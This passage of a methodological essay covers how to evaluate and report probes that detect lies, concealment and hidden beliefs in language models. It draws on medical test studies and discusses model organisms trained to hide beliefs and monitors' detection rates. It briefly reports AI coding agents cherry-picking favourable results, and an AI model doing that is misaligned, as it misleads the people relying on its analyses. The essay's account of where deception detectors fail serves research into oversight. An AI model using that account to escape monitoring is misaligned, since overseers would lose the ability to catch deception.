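The drop resembles what happened to CEA, but training isn't the only possible cause. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to make a model conceal what it knew about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also failed. Apparently these two can't detect this kind of concealment, whether it comes from prompts or training. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version and failed only on the trained one, so training is the likely cause of its failure. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a method can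 score near 0.5 and still produce a useful ranking, as the activation oracles did.

All four detectors did better on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. In medical terms, the detectors improved on the clear cases. This doesn't show that they also improve with capability on trained lies, because all the trained models were about the same size.

### Labels for a hidden belief

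Cooney and colleagues define a lie as asserting something one believes to be false, so the label "lie" is correct only if the model believes the opposite. They surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. Researchers had built these models for other purposes, so they had usually checked that the models behaved as intended. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say so by reflex, without representing the statement as false.

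In medical terms, unreliable labels are a faulty reference standard, and they can make a good detector look poor. Suppose a share q of the examples labelled as lies are sincere, and a detector scores them like honest replies. If its AUROC on the actual lies is A, the measured value will be (1 − q)A + q/2. With 40% of the lies mislabelled, a perfect detector would score 0.80. Unreliable labels can also inflate a score, because a detector that responds to a side effect of the training could score well on models that aren't lying at all.

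In three sets of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with no special training, admitted to having hidden goals, being trained to conceal things or gaming evaluations 17% to 27% of the time. Several earlier model organisms were built on this model, so a confession from one of them is weak evidence that it has a secret.

Cooney and colleagues therefore kept training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, then checked whether the belief affected the model's behaviour on new tasks that didn't ask about it. The models with the secret about gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of these tasks. This second check is like the year of follow-up in the embolism study, because both look for consequences of a condition that nobody can observe directly.

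The best detector, the judge, read the same written reasoning that was used to verify the beliefs, so its score of 0.82 can't fairly be compared with the others. Medical test studies face the same problem. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference standard distorts the difference between two tests' rates only a little in most realistic cases, but strongly when one test tends to make the same errors as the reference standard and the other does not. Here, the judge and the verification would both miss a belief that a model hid from its written reasoning, so that model would never enter the test set as a liar. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favours the judge. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still be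 useful alongside other tools in an audit.

### Differences between patients and models

Researchers who study lying in AI models have no equivalent of a biopsy to check what a model believes. Biopsies are imperfect too, since the pathologists in the prostate study agreed with one another on tumour grades only about as well as the AI models agreed with them (a weighted kappa of 0.799 against 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement). But pathologists agree on what a tumour is and can examine the tissue, while researchers who study lying have to infer a model's belief from what it writes and does. Proving that a model believes something contrary to what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so their test sets can contain only lies that some method can already expose, which again favours clear cases.

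Unlike doctors, probe researchers can manufacture cases. They can run the same model on two prompts that differ in a single word, while a doctor can't examine the same patient at the same moment with and without a disease. They can also produce thousands of examples with little effort, so small samples are easier to avoid than in medicine. However, manufactured cases reflect their makers' idea of deception. Researchers don't have capable models that deceive strategically of their own accord, so they can't study a consecutive series of them. For negatives, ordinary user traffic does provide a representative sample.

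A detector's accuracy figure applies to one version of a model. A new version has new weights, and the Did-You-Lie probe's failure on trained lies suggests that even fine-tuning can undo a detector's accuracy. Medical tests have less of this problem because human biology stays much the same, so a blood test that works this year will probably work next year. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and Ueda, 2026) found that radiology papers about language models often omit the version and the date of access, so readers can't tell which system the results describe.

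## What should a probe study report?

Most of the mistakes that raise a probe's score are easy to prevent before the researcher sees the results and hard to undo afterwards. Someone who has looked at the AUROC of every layer can no longer choose a layer as if they hadn't. The order of the work therefore matters:

1. State the claim: that two sets of examples are separable, that the activations encode a named concept, that the model knows more than it says, or that the probe works as a monitor.
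2. Before opening the test set, fix the sign of the probe, the rule for choosing the layer, the prompts, the metric and the rule for setting the threshold.
3. Choose all remaining settings by nested cross-validation, with related examples in the same fold.
4. Report the unfolded AUROC, the number of positives and negatives, and an interval from resampling whole groups.
5. Report the selection floor beside it.
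6. Report how well a text-only classifier does on the same examples and, for claims about knowledge, how well the model's logit margin does.
7. For a monitor, report the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate, name the negatives behind that rate, and work out what share of alarms would be true at a stated base rate.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
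| The two sets are separable | Unfolded AUROC on new groups, with interval, class counts and selection floor | Comparing a folded or best-layer score with 0.5 |
| The activations encode the concept | The same, plus text baselines, controls that differ only in the concept, and the right sign on new kinds of example | Naming the probe after its training label |
| The model knows more than it says | The same as for separability, plus a clear lead over the logit margin and over a text classifier trained on the same labels | Comparing the probe's AUROC with the accuracy of written answers |
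| The probe works as a monitor | True and false positive rates at a threshold set on separate data, with negatives from the intended use and a base rate | Quoting the AUROC, or a false positive rate from easy negatives |

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method shows. A typical case is a probing result written up as "the model encodes X". The share is uncertain because language models rated the claims, and seven models given the same instructions produced estimates from 34% to 66%. The word "encodes" also has no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues classify it as a claim about mechanism in the rating instructions, but as a claim about association in the checklist they offer to other researchers. A paper that uses the word should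 therefore define it.

### Settings to fix in advance

Even a full stop can change a result. Vicidomini ended every true or false sentence with one, so that the last token was the same in both versions. Without it, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models instead of 0.500. The full stop also affected a main conclusion. A logistic-regression probe beat the single truth direction by an average of 0.094 with the full stop, but by only 0.016 without it. The larger gap suggests that truth takes up more than one direction.

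*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) set its pass mark beforehand. At some depth, the probe had to reach an AUROC of 0.65 and beat both shuffled labels and a word-count classifier. A probe on the input vectors also had to stay within 0.10 of chance. The shuffled-label test is weak because the researchers shuffled the labels only 20 times, so a probe that beats every shuffle has a p-value of 1/21, barely under 5%.

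*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for such plans. Researchers who use it describe their pilot runs and decide in advance whether to drop, repeat or count the model's refusals. When a probe's labels come from the model's replies, dropping refusals changes which examples count as positive.

### Nested cross-validation on small datasets

Studies with few examples can still use the nested procedure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it with 100 prompts and activations of 8,192 numbers, choosing the penalty on large weights inside the training folds. It then repeated the whole procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. This gives each layer a valid p-value, but a claim about the best layer would need a floor computed by also selecting the best layer in each shuffled run.

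Vicidomini had 45 pairs of true and false sentences, and his chance baseline includes the search over 29 layers. With shuffled labels, the best layer averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of runs. The direction found with the real labels scored 0.938, so luck and layer choice don't explain the result.

Nested cross-validation may change a probe's score very little. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent the correctness of answers, reports an AUROC for Qwen2-7B of 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without. For GPT-2-Large, the score was higher with nesting, at 0.788 compared with 0.761. This check covered only the number of dimensions the probe could use, so it doesn't show that the choice of layer had as little effect on the scores.

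### Baselines have errors too

Villuri and colleagues want every probing claim to be reported with two baselines, the logit margin and the accuracy of the model's answers after correcting for its bias towards YES or NO. They found that changing the wording of the prompt could switch one model from answering YES to everything to answering NO to everything. Without these baselines, a comparison between the probe and the model's answers depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

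An untrained copy of the network is also worth probing when a paper makes claims about particular layers. In the EEG study by Jeon and colleagues, the middle layer's largest real advantage also appeared in a copy with random weights, so it came from the network's design, not its training.

Reporting the probe's score and the baseline side by side, each with an interval, lets readers judge both. Reporting only the difference can hide uncertainty in the baseline. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training, and subtracted the separation he would expect from differences in the text alone. The subtracted amount was an estimate, and it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label scores he was comparing against. When he included this variation, the p-value for one result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

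Zhang and colleagues come close to the format in step 7 for monitors, omitting only the base rate. Their combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasive answers has an AUROC of 0.943, and they report that it catches 35.9% of deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2% on neutral turns. If one run in 100 were deceptive and the 2% applied to whole runs, about 15% of the flagged runs would be deceptive. The real share would probably be lower, because a run has many turns and each one can trigger a false alarm.

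### A headline rewritten

Suppose a team reports an AUROC of 0.84 and concludes that the model knows it is being tested. All numbers here are illustrative. The team took a direction built from prompts that mention evaluation and applied it to 60 items (30 benchmark questions and 30 user requests) at each of the model's 32 layers. The questions came from ten templates and the requests from ten conversations, with three items from each. The team folded all 32 AUROCs and published the highest.

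| Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published score, folded, best of 32 layers | 0.84 |
| The same layer without folding | 0.16 |
| Selection floor for the published procedure | 0.81 |
| Sign fixed, layer chosen by nested cross-validation | 0.74 (0.53–0.88) |
| Selection floor for the nested procedure | 0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.83 |
| Logit margin when asked "Is this a test?" | 0.76 |

At the published layer, the direction gave user requests the higher score in 84% of pairs, the opposite of what a direction for "being tested" should do. That 84% is also less impressive than it looks beside the 50% expected by chance, because a useless direction would exceed 81% in 5% of searches over 32 layers. This floor assumes that items from one source have a correlation of 0.5, which doubles the variance, and that the 32 layers overlap enough to act like 16 independent ones.

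The nested procedure keeps the sign that the direction had when the team built it, so benchmark questions should score high. It chooses the layer on four-fifths of the sources and tests it on the rest. The resulting 0.74 is above its floor, but the interval almost reaches chance. The evidence supports this sentence:

"On 30 benchmark questions and 30 user requests, an evaluation direction scored the benchmark question higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval 53% to 88%). Word count and the model's yes-or-no preference separated the two sets about as well, at 83% and 76%."

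That is a claim about separability. Unlike the direction, the word-count classifier had labels for these items, so its higher score shows only that vocabulary would have been enough to separate them. The logit margin gives no evidence that the model has knowledge its outputs don't express. Thirty user requests are far too few to measure a 1% false positive rate for monitoring.

### SIEVE and the case for causal tests

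SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine), a 2026 framework for auditing probes, first requires a probe to beat chance and every text baseline on at least 50 held-out examples per class. The invented study would fail both the sample-size requirement and the comparison with word counts. SIEVE then requires two experiments on the model. One adds the probe direction to the activations to see whether this produces the behaviour, and the other removes the direction to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Both effects must exceed those of random directions. A study that lacks either experiment is rated "insufficient protocol", the rating SIEVE's developer gave Apollo Research's deception probes.

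The developer's main example is a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored. Its AUROC was 1.00 but fell to 0.50 after the developer deleted one prompt tag that marked the user as a free-tier customer. Deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The developer concluded that the probe had detected the tag rather than a belief.

This test can't distinguish a probe for the belief from one that only detects the tag. The model could infer from the tag that someone was monitoring it, so deleting the tag also removes the reason for the belief. Even a perfect probe for the belief would then fall to 0.50. A better test would replace the tag with the same information in different words, because a probe for the belief would still work while one that only detects the tag would fail. Adding the direction to the activations had no more effect than adding random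 directions, but the behaviour was so rare in this experiment that the developer considered the result inconclusive.

SIEVE can also confirm a probe. On prompts that shared the same trigger words, a direction for refusal had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Removing that direction lowered the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction hardly changed the rate.

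A claim that the model uses what the probe detects needs experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) studied networks trained on simulated fluid flow. One direction predicted a property of the flow almost perfectly, yet pushing the activations along it didn't change the network's output. A probe used as a monitor can work even if the direction it reads has no effect on the output, since it only has to raise the alarm at the right time.

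Passing a causal test doesn't establish what a direction means, either. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a small set of directions in three language models that could correct wrong judgments about arithmetic. These directions seemed to encode whether a sum was true. But on new examples, a probe on them predicted the model's own answer perfectly and the correct answer no better than chance.

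According to its developer, SIEVE can't check how a researcher selected the layer or the threshold. A probe could therefore pass with an inflated score because the researcher chose the layer that did best on the test data.

### Rules for comparisons and for wording

Noël asks studies that compare models to report the score for every prompt framing, the score of a direction without relevant content, and a full description of the processing choices. A reliable comparison needs an estimated total of about nine framing pairs, or 56 evaluation framings if the evaluation framings and the ordinary ones count as separate sources of variation. A claim that one model is more aware of tests than another needs that many, but a claim that one direction separates two sets of prompts in one model needs fewer.

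Noël also tested a rule that leaves the first and last layers out of the search. Few proposed rules are tested on new framings, but this one was, and Noël withdrew it because its effect on reliability could have been anything from −0.283 to +0.244.

Under Li and colleagues' rules, researchers may say that a probe distinguishes clean steps from a particular kind of attack on a particular dataset. They may not say that the probe detects malicious content if the interval for malicious against scrambled text includes 0.5. With only 20 tasks, intervals are so wide that this rule will sometimes forbid a true claim. Li and colleagues accept this, and add that an interval that includes 0.5 doesn't show that the probe ignores content.

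*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists six standards, including control tasks, simple probes, causal tests and checks across random seeds. None covers the probe's sign, choosing the layer on test data, or the false positive rate. It also advises treating probing as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments, which suits claims about mechanism better than claims about monitoring.

### What the extra work costs

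Most of these checks reuse activations that the researcher has already saved. Repeating a five-fold search over 32 layers for a thousand shuffles requires 160,000 probe fits, which take about 27 minutes at a hundredth of a second each. Adding inner folds multiplies that time, though a difference of means is much quicker to compute than a logistic regression. Noël's main experiments took about six hours on one consumer graphics card, and Modgil's three studies, which included training the networks, took about 70 hours.

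Suitable data take more work to produce. Braun requires two sets of questions that nobody could tell apart by their text alone, and notes that most benchmarks have no such matching set. Without one, researchers have to write matched examples or label real traffic. A team that lacks the resources to do this can still publish the separability result and leave out the stronger claim.

### Will a checklist just collect ticks?

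Experience with checklists in AI research is discouraging. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 answers that authors gave for EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. When authors answered "no" to an item, 44.9% of their justifications were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. In 6% of the checklists, some answers contradicted others.

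*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the rise began before the first of these conferences introduced a checklist in 2019. After that year, growth in open code sped up slightly, from 4.2 to 5.8 percentage points a year, while growth in the use of open datasets slowed. The share of papers describing their hardware grew by 7.6 points a year, up from 0.5. As with the STARD checklist in medicine, the item that improved most is easy to add to a finished paper.

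Reporting rules for probes should require numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. An author can tick "we considered surface features" without doing anything, but if a word-count baseline has an AUROC of 0.83 and the probe has 0.74, readers can see that the baseline did better, whatever the author's attitude. An author acting in bad faith can still pick a weak baseline or easy negatives. Publishing the scores for every example would let others try a stronger baseline.

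### Room to explore

Researchers often don't know in advance which layer, prompt or concept will be interesting, and a plan fixed too early could stop them from finding out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends curiosity-driven projects, provided researchers limit their time and then validate what they find on a concrete task. Joshi and colleagues likewise say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration.

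A probe study can include exploratory analyses and still meet strict reporting standards if it labels the exploratory results and confirms the important ones on fresh data. Li and colleagues fixed their probe and its pass marks before training, then added the scrambled-banner control after seeing the 0.998 result. They disclose this and call their interpretation of the control exploratory. A rule against unplanned analyses would have prevented this worthwhile control.

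Modgil marks every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. The confirmatory results were less favorable than the others. The first study's hypothesis failed, and the other two studies' hypotheses were only partly supported. In the third study, a predicted direction appeared in three of five new training runs, one short of the number Modgil had required beforehand. Without that requirement, three out of five could easily have been taken as a success.

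Labels matter more as searching becomes easier. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that AI coding agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. An agent can try hundreds of combinations of layer and prompt in an afternoon, and the finished paper may report only one.

Fresh data also lose their value when researchers repeatedly consult them and revise their method in response. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that a held-out set used this way becomes part of the search. In the second and third of Modgil's studies, the code loaded the test set only when the final evaluation script requested it and the written plan was on record, unchanged.
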